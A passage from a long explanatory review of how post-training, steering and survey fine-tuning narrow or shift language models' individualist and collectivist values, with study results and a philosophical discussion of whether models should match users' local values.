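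Ziaei applied this to Llama 3.1 70B and to Tulu 3, an open assistant built on it. A copy of Tulu 3 is available from each stage of its post-training. In the table, the Western group is Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The other countries are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. The last row shows a version that Ziaei trained further on survey answers.

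| Stage | Answers exactly right | Retention, all | Retention, Western | Retention, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| After DPO, then survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed half of the spread among the simulated people and improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Before it, the simulated Nigerians and Germans both varied somewhat more than real people do. Fine-tuning removed far more of the differences among simulated people in the non-Western countries than in the Western ones. The later stages of post-training changed little.

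Part of the base model's high figure reflects noise, since random answers also vary. The base model missed the person's real answer by 1.12 points on average, compared with 0.93 after supervised fine-tuning. But the overall pattern of its answers in each country was closer to people's than that of any other model in the study. So supervised fine-tuning seems to have removed some realistic disagreement along with the noise.

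The size of the loss depends on the recipe and the model. Meta's assistant version of the same Llama base model had a retention of 0.71, compared with 0.60 for the finished Tulu. The gap between the groups of countries appeared in every post-trained model except those in one small Qwen family, where it never exceeded 0.08. The gap is therefore hard to attribute to post-training alone, and Ziaei concludes that the base model matters too.

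Ziaei further trained the DPO version of Tulu on real answers to 15 other World Values Survey questions, using data from all 12 countries. Accuracy rose by eight points, but retention fell from 0.64 to 0.50. Retention was 0.87 for Britain, compared with 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.11 for Nigeria, where the simulated respondents had almost stopped disagreeing.

This is partly because training that rewards correct answers pushes a model toward the most common answer. Always giving each country's most common answer would be correct 63.2 percent of the time, more often than any of the models, but would produce no spread. This doesn't fully explain the loss in Africa. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser who knew only the 60-word descriptions would retain about 0.31 on average, and the results for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya are all lower. The comparison is rough because 0.31 is an average over all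 the countries, but it suggests that the model ignores differences between Africans included in the descriptions.

Sampling more randomly doesn't bring the disagreement back. When Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1, retention for the survey-trained Tulu rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. Sending one prompt in 20 to a different model with no survey training raised overall retention from 0.51 to 0.62 on the prompts set aside for this test, but retention for Nigeria still reached only 0.36.

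When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the survey-trained Tulu answered "never" for all 1,544 people it simulated, and GPT-4o also gave the same answer every time. The real Kenyan average was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. Most people would want a chatbot to say "never" when giving its own view, but a researcher who used these simulations to plan a campaign against domestic violence in Kenya would wrongly conclude that nobody needed persuading.

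The results are weak evidence about the default leaning, because the models were playing specific people. The questions also don't test individualism well. One asks how important family is in life, and nearly everyone in every country says it is very important. The models got about nine in ten of these answers right, with hardly any spread and little loss. Questions about what adult children owe their parents would divide people more.

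The loss of spread also matters for steerability, a model's ability to answer faithfully from a viewpoint it is told to take. The instruction has no effect if the model gives the same answer whether it is told to be a traditional Nigerian or a liberal one.

### Why Japan?

The narrowing after post-training also appears when models choose their own examples, and it isn't only toward the West. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions about culture that name no country, such as which values shape family life, and told models to choose one themselves. Across 24 languages, models usually chose a country where people speak the prompt's language. Otherwise, they most often chose Japan or the United States.

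To find out when this preference appears, the researchers compared base models with their post-trained versions, using only English prompts. They counted the countries each model named and measured how evenly the mentions were spread, from 0 (one country gets every mention) to 1 (every country gets the same number). After post-training, Mistral-7B named 160 countries instead of 91, but evenness fell from 0.81 to 0.63, because the model named more countries once or twice and a few far more often. Evenness also fell in every other model except one version of Google's Gemma, where it rose by 0.01.

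The Allen Institute for AI develops its OLMo models in the open, so the researchers could test each stage separately. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, evenness was 0.84 in the base model, 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.64 in the final model. A larger version lost evenness too, but regained about half of it in the later stages. As with Tulu, the biggest change came from fine-tuning on example answers.

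This is not a measure of individualism. A model that picks Japan may go on to describe children's duties to their parents, so frequent mentions of Japan could make its answers more collectivist. The study does show that a model can become less varied without simply becoming more Western.

Other evidence points more clearly to the United States. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked models 44 factual questions in 12 languages, such as what the legal drinking age or the emergency number is, without naming a country. In languages other than English, post-trained models in every family compared included the American answer more often than their base versions did.

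Part of the increase occurs because post-trained models tend to list several possible answers, and the researchers counted an American answer even when it appeared beside the correct local one. When asked in Korean for the international phone code, one model gave the codes for South Korea, the United States and Japan. The models whose lists grew most also showed the largest rise in American answers, with a correlation of 0.95. Across all 32 models in the study, 6.5 percent of answers gave an American fact instead of the local one, and another 17.5 percent added an American fact needlessly.

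Post-training may change advice in a similar way. A base model might write only that the daughter should stay. A chatbot might add that she could hire a carer, set boundaries or take the job for a trial year. Graders would probably score the longer answer as more individualist, even if the chatbot had no preference among the options. To distinguish an individualist preference from a longer list of options, researchers would need to record which option the model recommends as well as which ones it mentions.

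### Who writes and judges the examples?

If most of post-training's effect on the leaning comes from supervised fine-tuning, it matters who writes the example answers and what the answers are about. Cohere Labs found signs of culture in 65 percent of the pretraining samples it tagged, but in only 12 percent of a large set of prompts for supervised fine-tuning. The share was 18 percent in a preference dataset and below 1 percent in data for teaching reasoning.

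Much of the drop occurs because post-training includes a lot of mathematics and code. But even within the social sciences, the share fell from 87 to 39 percent. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall, because the researchers tagged whole documents from pretraining but only the prompts from post-training, and a long document is more likely to mention a holiday or a custom. Human annotators also often disagreed about what counts as cultural.

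How people collected the data also affected how much cultural content it had. In the Aya dataset, for which a large international community wrote new prompts, 68 percent of the samples had cultural content. A developer who wants to train a model on different views of family duty could ask a similar community to write the example answers as well as the prompts.

Many people instead suspect that the leaning comes from the raters who compare answers during RLHF. Jeripity Venkata lists them, alongside the training text, as one plausible cause of the individualist advice in the audit. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), by Michael Ryan, William Held and Diyi Yang, compared models before and after post-training. It found that post-training widened some gaps between English dialects and between countries' opinions, but improved performance in several other languages.

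The raters' nationality may matter less than this suggests, at least for models trained on public data. OpenAI's models wrote the answers in WildChat and Alpaca, and language models rated the answers in UltraFeedback, one of the two preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used. A company in Beijing or Abu Dhabi could hire only local staff and still give its assistant the stance of OpenAI's models by training it on their answers, a process called distillation.

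Researchers could measure the raters' influence by asking people in Nigeria and the United States to compare the same pairs of answers, where only one answer in each pair puts the family first. They would then train two copies of a model, one on each group's choices. If the copies gave the same advice, the raters' nationality would be a poor explanation for the leaning.

### What developers ask for

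Developers also publish documents on how they want their models to behave, which give personal autonomy a prominent place. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) dates Anthropic's first constitution to May 2023. It was a list of separate principles, a few of which favoured answers unlikely to offend a non-Western audience. Anthropic replaced it in January 2026 with *Claude's Constitution*, in which it asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to be wary of flattening the differences between the world's traditions.

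Anthropic argues in *Claude's new constitution* that a list of rules is not enough, because a model needs to understand the reasons for a rule to use good judgement in new situations. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, the company uses the document both to produce training examples and to rank answers. The constitution could therefore influence Claude during both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation.

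OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, including human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes following relevant social norms. In the earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" and gives this as a reason for having models follow instructions instead of judging for themselves what is good for society.

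Respect for autonomy is not quite the same as individualism. A chatbot can help the daughter choose freely and then help her plan a move back to her father's town. But treating the choice as hers alone already favours individualism. In a strongly collectivist family, her father, brothers and aunts may all expect a say, and she may agree that they should have one. Respect for social norms favours collectivism, so a model's leaning depends heavily on whether it puts autonomy or social norms first when they conflict.

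No published study appears to link any of these documents to a measured leaning. The newest ones can't explain the advice in Jeripity Venkata's audit, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each came out before its developer's newest document. Earlier versions might have had a similar effect, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Spec much like the old one in philosophy and practice.

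Claude and GPT-5.4 also had nearly the same average score in the audit, although different companies wrote their principles. The documents may have made little difference, or both may have moved the models toward autonomy. A developer could test its own document's effect by training two copies of the same base model, one on examples generated from the full document and the other on examples generated from a version without the passages on autonomy.

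## Do the shifts made by post-training last, and can they be reversed?

Post-training can change a model's answers on topics the training never covered, and can stop it from following requests for the opposite view. In the main experiment on the subject, a modest amount of further training restored most of the model's ability to follow them. It's less clear whether a shift toward individualism would survive further training on an unrelated task such as coding. Researchers can also shift a model's leaning deliberately, but training it on survey answers tends to make it give similar answers for people from very different countries.

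### Training a model to take one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models toward one side of a value disagreement and tested them during training. They took their questions from *CDEval*, the benchmark built on Hofstede's six dimensions. GPT-4 wrote its 2,953 questions, and research students checked them. Each question describes an everyday decision and offers two actions, one for each end of a dimension. In one of the 472 questions about individualism, for example, the individualist choice might be to assess students on their own performance.

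For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each end, for a total of twelve copies per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama. They left out of the training every question about work and family and a third of the questions on other topics.

They then tested each copy in three ways. First, they gave it a neutral prompt and recorded how often it chose the side it had learned. Second, they told it to put one side first, such as personal choice, then gave it the opposite instruction, and recorded how often it followed both. Third, they described one side's principle and asked which of the two actions fitted it. The table shows the averages for Llama's twelve copies. The last two columns come from answers in the model's own words, which another language model rated from 1 to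 7. In the "default" column, 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side. In the "instructed" column, 7 is fully on the requested side.

| Llama-3.1 | Chooses trained side | Follows both instructions | Recognises both views | Own words, default | Own words, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 0.9% | 11% | 6.09 | 5.85 |
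| After extra training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% | 5.44 | 6.63 |

Each dimension has one copy trained in each direction, so the starting values for the trained side are exactly balanced. These results show what one-sided training can do, not what has happened to any commercial chatbot, because real assistants learn many goals at once.

The results for individualism alone follow the same pattern. Before training, Llama had no clear default on individualism, though it did on the other five dimensions. After training toward individualism, it followed both instructions on at most 0.9 percent of the questions. After the extra training described below, that figure rose to at least 77 percent, and the individualist and collectivist copies each still chose the side they were trained toward at least 92 percent of the time.

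### Why a small preference can become a near-certainty

RLHF balances two aims. It raises the average reward of the model's answers, and it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point:

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A larger β weakens the penalty. When the model has two possible answers, the best solution to this trade-off is

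new odds = old odds × exp(β × reward gap)

The reward gap is the difference between the two answers' rewards. Because the gap is inside an exponential, a weak enough penalty makes the model almost certain to give the higher-reward answer, even when the gap is small.

Dierking and colleagues trained separate reward models on simulated raters who were unanimous, split about 75 to 25, or split about 55 to 45. The table gives the typical gap on the individualism questions and how often the reward model favoured the majority's side on work and family questions it hadn't seen. The last two columns apply the formula to a model that starts out undecided.

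| Raters | Reward gap | Favours majority's side, work and family | Chance of majority's answer, β = 5 | Chance of majority's answer, β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All individualist | 0.16 | 95% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 75% individualist | 0.14 | 87% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 55% individualist | 0.01 | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| 55% collectivist | 0.00 | 67% | about 50% | about 50% |
| 75% collectivist | 0.26 | 99% | 79% | over 99.9% |
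| All collectivist | 0.50 | 99% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The view of a quarter of the raters can therefore almost disappear from the finished model. If three in four raters think the daughter should take the job abroad, a model trained with a weak penalty could recommend it nearly every time.

The measured results broadly agree. With unanimous raters, Llama chose the trained side on 52 percent of questions at β = 5 and 90 percent at β = 50, averaged over all six dimensions. At β = 1000, the strongest setting, the figure was 93 percent with raters split 75 to 25 and 70 percent with raters split 55 to 45. These figures are rough because the RLHF-trained copies gave the two answer letters, on average, less than half of their total probability, so they would often have written something other than either letter.

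### New topics and new formats

The shift spread easily to topics missing from the training. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama chose the trained side on 99 percent of questions about work and 99 percent of questions about family. A developer could therefore change a model's advice about families without training it on any examples about families. A leaning is also harder to trace to its source, because the examples that caused it may be about other topics, such as schools or holidays.

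The shift also carried over to written answers, although the copies had trained only on multiple-choice questions. These answers moved about 70 percent of the way from balanced to the far end of the scale, and most of this movement came in the first 48 of more than 1,300 training steps.

All the questions come from one benchmark, and GPT-4 wrote them to fit Hofstede's dimensions. The family questions may therefore resemble the training questions in style more than a real user's question would. The researchers also trained each copy only once, so the results don't show how much chance contributed.

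### When the user asks for the other view

The fall from 88 to 0.9 percent in following instructions looks drastic partly because the measure is strict. A copy that always picks the individualist action fails every question, even though it complies whenever the user asks for individualism. The failures came from requests for the side the copies had been trained against.

The same copies did much better when they answered in their own words. When told to argue for the opposing side, they averaged 5.12 out of 7, compared with 6.28 before training, so their answers were weaker but still leaned the way the instruction asked. A user who asks a chatbot to make the case for staying with her father might therefore get a reasonable, if weaker, answer from a model that always picks the job in a multiple-choice test.

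The strength of the training also matters. After DPO, GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side almost every time, whatever the strength. At the mildest setting it still followed both instructions on over 80 percent of the questions, but at the strongest it did so on fewer than 25 percent. A model can therefore have a strong default and still take another view on request.

Dierking and colleagues examined whether the copies failed because they couldn't identify the action that matched the requested view, or because they chose a different action despite identifying the right one. In most failures, the copy also misidentified the matching action. So they trained the finished Llama copies further, only on identifying which action fits a given principle. The copies then followed instructions slightly better than the original Llama and mostly kept their trained default.

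The repair is useful, but it doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the problem. The recognition and instruction prompts are nearly identical, so training on one may simply improve performance on the other, as the researchers acknowledge. Even before training, Llama followed both instructions on more questions than it could recognise, so recognition isn't strictly necessary for following them.

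Another experiment in the paper also fits the explanation poorly. The researchers trained a model to answer political survey questions either like very liberal Democrats or like very conservative Republicans. Its success at following both instructions fell from 46 to 31 percent, while its recognition of the two groups' answers rose from 13 to 33 percent. Training on recognition still raised the two figures, to 66 and 64 percent respectively.

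The repair also had side effects. One copy, trained toward a short-term outlook, largely lost its default as the trained side's share dropped to 35 percent. Another copy gave usable written answers only 21 percent of the time. Anyone using the method on a real assistant would need to check its ordinary writing as well as its answers about values.

### Does the shift survive further training?

Developers often train a model again after its main post-training, and businesses adapt models to their own work. The best-known evidence on the effects of this further training comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), by Jiaming Ji and colleagues. They found that models tend to return toward their earlier behaviour, a property they called elasticity. In one set of tests, they trained models to write positive reviews or give safe answers, then trained them on opposite examples. Models that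 had received more of the first round of training lost the behaviour it taught faster at first. The loss slowed as they approached how they had behaved before that round.

Their explanation draws on data compression. A model fits all its training data into a limited number of adjustable values, and pretraining uses vastly more text than post-training. When new training changes those values, the patterns from the smaller dataset weaken first. The rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

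If the finding by Ji and colleagues also applies to individualism, a leaning from pretraining could return after a developer had trained it away. But they tested sentiment and safety, not cultural values, and their later training directly opposed the earlier training. A leaning toward family duty might last much longer if the later training was about mathematics.

The repair of Llama was also a small test of whether cultural values last through further training. After thousands of further training steps on recognition questions, ten of the twelve copies still chose their trained side at least 92 percent of the time. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference optimisation left many stances from supervised fine-tuning in place, which also suggests that values can persist through a later stage. Neither result contradicts elasticity, because the later training mostly didn't reward the opposite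 values.

Researchers could easily test directly whether elasticity applies here. They could train a model toward collectivism, then train it further on code or customer-service conversations, asking it the same questions about family duty at intervals. If elasticity applies, its answers should drift back toward those of the original model, and larger models should drift faster.

### Building a mix of views into training

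A developer may prefer to avoid a one-sided default in the first place. Dierking and colleagues propose a method called stance-distribution matching, in which the developer chooses how often each view should appear. The training objective then gets a second penalty:

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model − (1/η) × distance from the chosen mix

A smaller η gives more weight to the developer's chosen mix. Under ordinary RLHF, the less rewarded view disappears as β grows, but with the second penalty its share approaches a fixed limit. Suppose the developer wants an even split and individualist answers earn 0.16 more reward. If η is 1, the individualist share levels off at about 54 percent as β grows. If η is 50, it levels off above 99.9 percent, so the method works only if the second penalty is strong enough.

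In the ideal case, the penalty changes only how often each view appears. Within both the individualist and the collectivist answers, the model is still most likely to give the ones with the highest reward. A developer could therefore train for clear, helpful writing without losing either view.

One language model decides which prompts involve the chosen dimension, and another rates the answers from 1 to 7. The training program keeps a running count of recent ratings and rewards answers that bring the count closer to the target. In a trial on individualism, the researchers rewarded indulgent answers while aiming for an even split between individualism and collectivism. The distance from the target fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because the share of neutral answers fell from 24 to 14 percent. In a similar trial on hierarchy, the distance fell from 0.58 to 0.24. The researchers think individualism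 was harder because many of its questions also involve indulgence, so the two goals conflicted.

The program counts answers across all relevant prompts together, so it can't guarantee a mix of answers to any one question. A model could meet an even target by always telling daughters to take the job abroad and always telling students to keep the degree their parents chose.

### Moving the leaning from inside the model

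The changes training makes to a model last until somebody trains it again or restores an old copy. A technique called steering leaves the model itself unchanged and alters its internal calculations while it answers, so the original behaviour returns as soon as the steering is switched off.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal state as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. The researchers took 16 statements from the 1995 individualism–collectivism scale and had a language model write 20 situations for each statement, with an individualist and a collectivist reaction to every situation. They looked for features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than for the other. They then added a multiple of a feature to the internal state of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model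 as it wrote.

Turning one feature up made the model write that "being independent and self-reliant is of paramount importance", while turning it down made the model stress connection with others. A feature in a different layer had much the same effect.

The individualism experiment was only a pilot, and its evidence consists of unscored example answers. The examples use a steering strength of 20 in each direction. The main personality experiments used a strength of 5, which the researchers chose because it did little harm to the model's writing. Even in those experiments, steering one trait also changed other behaviour. For example, making the model more agreeable slightly weakened its performance on tasks that required assertiveness. Steering a feature for collectivism could easily have similar effects, such as making the model more deferential at work when the developer wanted only to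 change its advice about parents.

Dang and colleagues took measurements, but on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map rather than on individualism. They ran each training dilemma through a model twice, once with each option, and recorded the model's internal state for each. The average difference between the two states gives a direction, such as from survival toward self-expression values. They then added a multiple of this direction to the states in four of the model's layers.

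They aimed for the positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam, and also tried a prompt with a detailed profile of a typical person from the country. The table shows how far each model was from India on the map. The last column gives the share of correct answers on a general knowledge test, averaged over the four countries, before and after combining the profile with steering.

| Model | No change | Profile only | Profile and steering | Knowledge test |
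|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.66 | 2.55 | 0.75 | 61% → 54% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.86 | 59% → 58% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 3.59 | 2.40 | 0.63 | 73% → 70% |

Steering brought Gemma and Qwen much closer to India but moved Llama only a little. For Denmark, adding steering to the profile moved Gemma further away, from 1.19 units to 1.63.

The close matches are also less impressive than they look. The profile states the country's typical answers on the same ten topics the dilemmas cover, and the researchers chose the steering strength that brought the model closest to the country on a separate set of dilemmas. Some profiles are also wrong. They describe the typical Dane as "Not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "Not at all happy", although most people in both countries say in surveys that they are happy. The researchers probably read the happiness scale backwards.

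The two axes also moved together, which is a more fundamental limit. Without the profile, each unit of movement along the intended axis brought 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other. A developer who steered a model to be more tolerant would probably also make it less religious. The axes are correlated across countries too (0.47), so the models may have learned a real connection. But this kind of steering would have trouble representing the many people who are both tolerant and devout.

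### Training on a country's answers

The most common way to move a model toward a particular culture is to fine-tune it on that culture's data. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, researchers asked three models how important God is in life, on behalf of 63 groups from the United States, Slovakia and China, each defined by sex, age and education. They compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of real people's answers, and tried fine-tuning on the groups that a model represented worst.

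When Bielik, a Polish model, answered as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education, 90 percent of its answers were 5 out of 10. The most common answer among real men in that group was 10. The researchers then trained Bielik on answers to other survey questions from the five groups it matched worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples and under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The mismatch shrank by 16.8 percent, with improvement for all five groups.

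But the problem partly moved to other groups. The five groups Bielik did worst on were all American before the training and all elderly Chinese after it. One question about religion is a narrow test and doesn't directly measure individualism, but the result shows why a developer should check the groups it didn't train on.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, looked for a more general cost. They trained six models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, with 20 people per country. The models then answered 31 questions as 80 other people from each country, based on details such as age, class and education. The researchers scored how similar two answers were. On a question with ordered options, they used

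similarity = 1 − (distance between the answers / greatest possible distance)

On a five-point scale, for example, answers of 2 and 4 have a similarity of 0.5. On other questions, similarity is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Fit is the average similarity between the model's answer and the real person's. Diversity is the average dissimilarity between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100.

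Fit improved in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity fell sharply in all of them, as the table shows. Real people scored 37.9.

| Model | Diversity before | After training on all 14 countries | After training without the US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1 | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
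| Mistral | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Leaving out the American and Australian answers didn't reduce the loss of diversity, so the loss wasn't simply a result of Western data. In the most extreme case, Gemma-2 gave nearly the same answers whether it was playing a Nigerian or a New Zealander.

As with the Tulu model that Ziaei trained on survey answers, some of the better fit came from guessing the most common human answer, which the trained models gave more often than people did. For example, when asked how often they attend religious services, 39 percent of people chose the most popular of seven options, and the trained models chose it far more often. On questions with ordered options, a middle answer is also a safe guess, because it is never very far from anyone's answer.

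Some loss of diversity is reasonable. As in Ziaei's study, part of the untrained models' variation may be noise. The human figure of 37.9 is also too high a target, because no model could reproduce all human disagreement from short descriptions. But a score near zero means the model's answers barely vary even by country.

The one-sided Llama copies showed a similar loss. Zhang and colleagues trained on answers from many countries, but the models still became less responsive to the description of the person they were playing. A developer could report a better match with the world's population without noticing that country cues now had almost no effect on the model's answers.

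Separate training for each country might avoid this. One common method, LoRA, freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional values, called an adapter, which the developer can attach or remove. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, an earlier project called CultureLLM trained a separate adapter for each culture. If India has its own adapter, training on data from New Zealand can't make the model's Indians sound like New Zealanders. The Indian adapter could still reduce Indians to their most common answer, so its training data would need examples of how they disagree.

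The examples also need to resemble the situations in which people will use the model. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* reports a study of more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Their answers to abstract value questionnaires only weakly predicted what they prioritized in concrete situations, and the same person's priorities could reverse from one topic to another. People could also reach the same decision for different reasons. A daughter might turn down a job to stay with her father out of duty, or because she never much wanted the job. A model trained only on her survey answers, or only on her decision, could not learn which reason was hers.

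## Should a model match the values of the user's country?

A model needs to know what people in the user's country think, but that doesn't mean it should recommend what most of them would. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to keep her job after she marries. Her fiancé's family expects her to stop working. She likes the job but doesn't want to begin the marriage with a quarrel. Most survey respondents in her country would tell her to quit.

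A model could answer as most people in the user's country would, defend the user's freedom to decide, or set out several views and help her apply her own values. All three approaches treat her as an individual with separate interests, and some philosophers object to that starting point.

### The case for local values

The best reason for a model to match local values is that one model advises so many people. An aunt who thinks every wife should earn her own salary influences one family, but a chatbot with the same leaning gives that advice to couples in Dhaka, Cairo and Ohio, who might gradually come to live more alike. Nobody in Dhaka chose this, and the company that trained the model may not have intended it.

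There is some evidence of such a pull in writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short English texts about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided, while others saw short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food it suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

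The researchers converted each text into numbers that represent its meaning, then compared texts on the same topic. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, where 1 is the maximum. A program that guessed the writer's nationality was right 90.6 percent of the time for unaided texts and 83.5 percent for texts written with suggestions. On the emails, which contain few obvious cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent.

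Agarwal and colleagues compared each country's assisted texts with the other country's unaided ones to see which group was moving toward the other. The suggestions moved Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations toward Americans' unaided style, and Americans' writing 0.12 toward Indians'. Indians may have moved further partly because they used the suggestions more. Suggestions supplied 53 percent of their text and 42 percent of the Americans'. The suggestions also made texts from the same country more alike.

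There was little sign that the suggestions changed what people liked. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote unaided chose Christmas as their favourite festival, as did five of the 36 who saw suggestions. Their descriptions changed more clearly. Unaided texts about Diwali often described worship and the festival's religious meaning, while assisted ones tended toward sweets, gifts and family gatherings. This supports the worry that a shared tool makes writing blander and more Western, but it doesn't show that the tool changes anyone's opinion about marriage.

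Matching national opinion is also a poor remedy because it would preserve differences between countries by reducing differences within them. Suppose 70 percent of people in the woman's country would tell her to resign and 30 percent would tell her to stay. A model that always gave the majority's answer would put pressure on the minority and might shrink it. A model that gave both answers in proportion would tell seven women in ten to resign and three to stay, regardless of their circumstances.

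### From a survey result to a reason

A survey shows what other people think. Concluding from it that the woman should resign requires another premise, such as moral relativism. On this view, what is right for her depends on her society's standards, and there is no further question of whether those standards are correct.

Relativism would justify matching, but it implies that anyone who campaigns against a custom is wrong until most people agree with them. It also leaves unclear which society counts when a user's country, city, profession and religious community disagree. And it can't support a universal rule that everyone should respect local values, because under relativism that rule would hold only in societies that accept it.

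Someone can defend matching a model's values to the user's country and still believe that the same moral principles hold everywhere. Neighbours' disapproval may make a user's life harder, and she may owe her fiancé's family some consideration. A foreign company may also be wrong to campaign against a country's customs, even bad ones.

But these reasons don't justify simply giving the majority's answer. Disapproval is one drawback to weigh against her salary and her enjoyment of the work. The company's lack of standing is a reason for restraint, but telling her to resign is no more restrained than telling her to stay. If most people oppose married women working because childcare is scarce, the model should tell her about the shortage so she can judge whether it matters in her case.

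The survey questions are also more general than hers. A respondent may agree that men should provide for the family and still advise a particular woman to keep working because her fiancé has debts.

### Protecting her choice

*Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, a 1997 Boston Review essay by the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, explains why a culture's claims shouldn't settle a question like this. Okin was writing about whether states should give cultural and religious groups special legal rights, but much of her argument applies to advice.

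Okin argues that many of the customs that groups most want to protect concern marriage, divorce and the family, so women bear most of the burden. Yet elders and men often speak for the group. She wants anyone who claims rights for a group to make sure its women have been consulted. As evidence of a double standard, she notes that India, Jordan, Israel and other countries entered reservations to the United Nations convention on discrimination against women, objecting especially to the article on equal rights in marriage. She found no such reservations to the convention on racial discrimination.

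A survey is better than a council of elders because it includes women, but an average can hide disagreement between women and men, or between young women and their mothers. Liberal defenders of group rights say that people need a secure culture to develop self-respect and choose how to live. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, Okin (1998) replies that a person's place within the culture matters at least as much. A culture that teaches a girl to defer to men may give her a strong sense of belonging but few real choices.

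Okin's most useful argument for the bride's decision comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who held that how easily people can leave an arrangement affects how much say they have within it. Okin applies this to marriage. A husband who can leave more easily than his wife, and loses less money by leaving, has more power over everyday decisions, even if nobody mentions divorce. She describes an Indian woman whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years and five children. The Supreme Court ordered him to support her, but parliament responded in 1986 with a law that, by Okin's account, removed Muslim women's claim to lasting support. Indian law has changed since then, but the example shows what a wife without an income can risk.

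Giving up the job could therefore leave the woman with fewer choices later. A model designed to protect her freedom should tell her so, and might mention savings in her own name or a period of leave. It needn't tell her to keep working, because some women want to stay at home and pressing them to keep their jobs would override that wish. The advice audit described earlier found strongly individualist answers about a married woman's career, but the user in that case had already said she didn't want to give it up.

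The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, replying to Okin, agrees that forced marriage and the suppression of women are wrong. But he calls it patronising to treat women who don't share a feminist view of their situation as victims of indoctrination. He grants that some may be brainwashed, but thinks outsiders should neither accept everything women say about their lives nor replace it with their own account. His example is Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys at school how they wanted to be treated.

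In Parekh's view, outsiders may "rightly demand respect for certain basic rights, but go no further". For a chatbot, this would mean telling the woman that nobody may force her to resign, without lecturing her on what a modern wife should do. Pressure within a family can fall well short of force, though. Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism are in tension. Parekh counts Kukathas among the liberals who require communities to let dissenting members leave. But the freedom to leave is worth much less to a woman with no income whose parents won't take her back.

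People in the woman's own country have very probably long disagreed about wives and work, so a model can't safely assume that keeping the job is the Western answer and resigning is the local one. The literary theorist Homi Bhabha, another of Okin's critics, points out that liberalism isn't a foreign value to many people from formerly colonised countries. Okin herself cites activists from poorer countries who fought cultural excuses for violating women's rights at the 1995 United Nations conference in Beijing.

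Protecting her choice requires the claim that she is entitled to decide even if her society says otherwise. Relativism can't support this claim, and people who make it usually appeal to human rights.

### Are Western answers better for human rights?

A developer might worry that making a model less Western would also make it less respectful of women's rights. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested this with five older models. They gave each model questions from the World Values Survey without naming a country, then ranked countries by how closely people's answers matched the model's. They measured how this ranking correlated with others, including rankings of how Western or democratic the countries are, with 1 meaning complete agreement.

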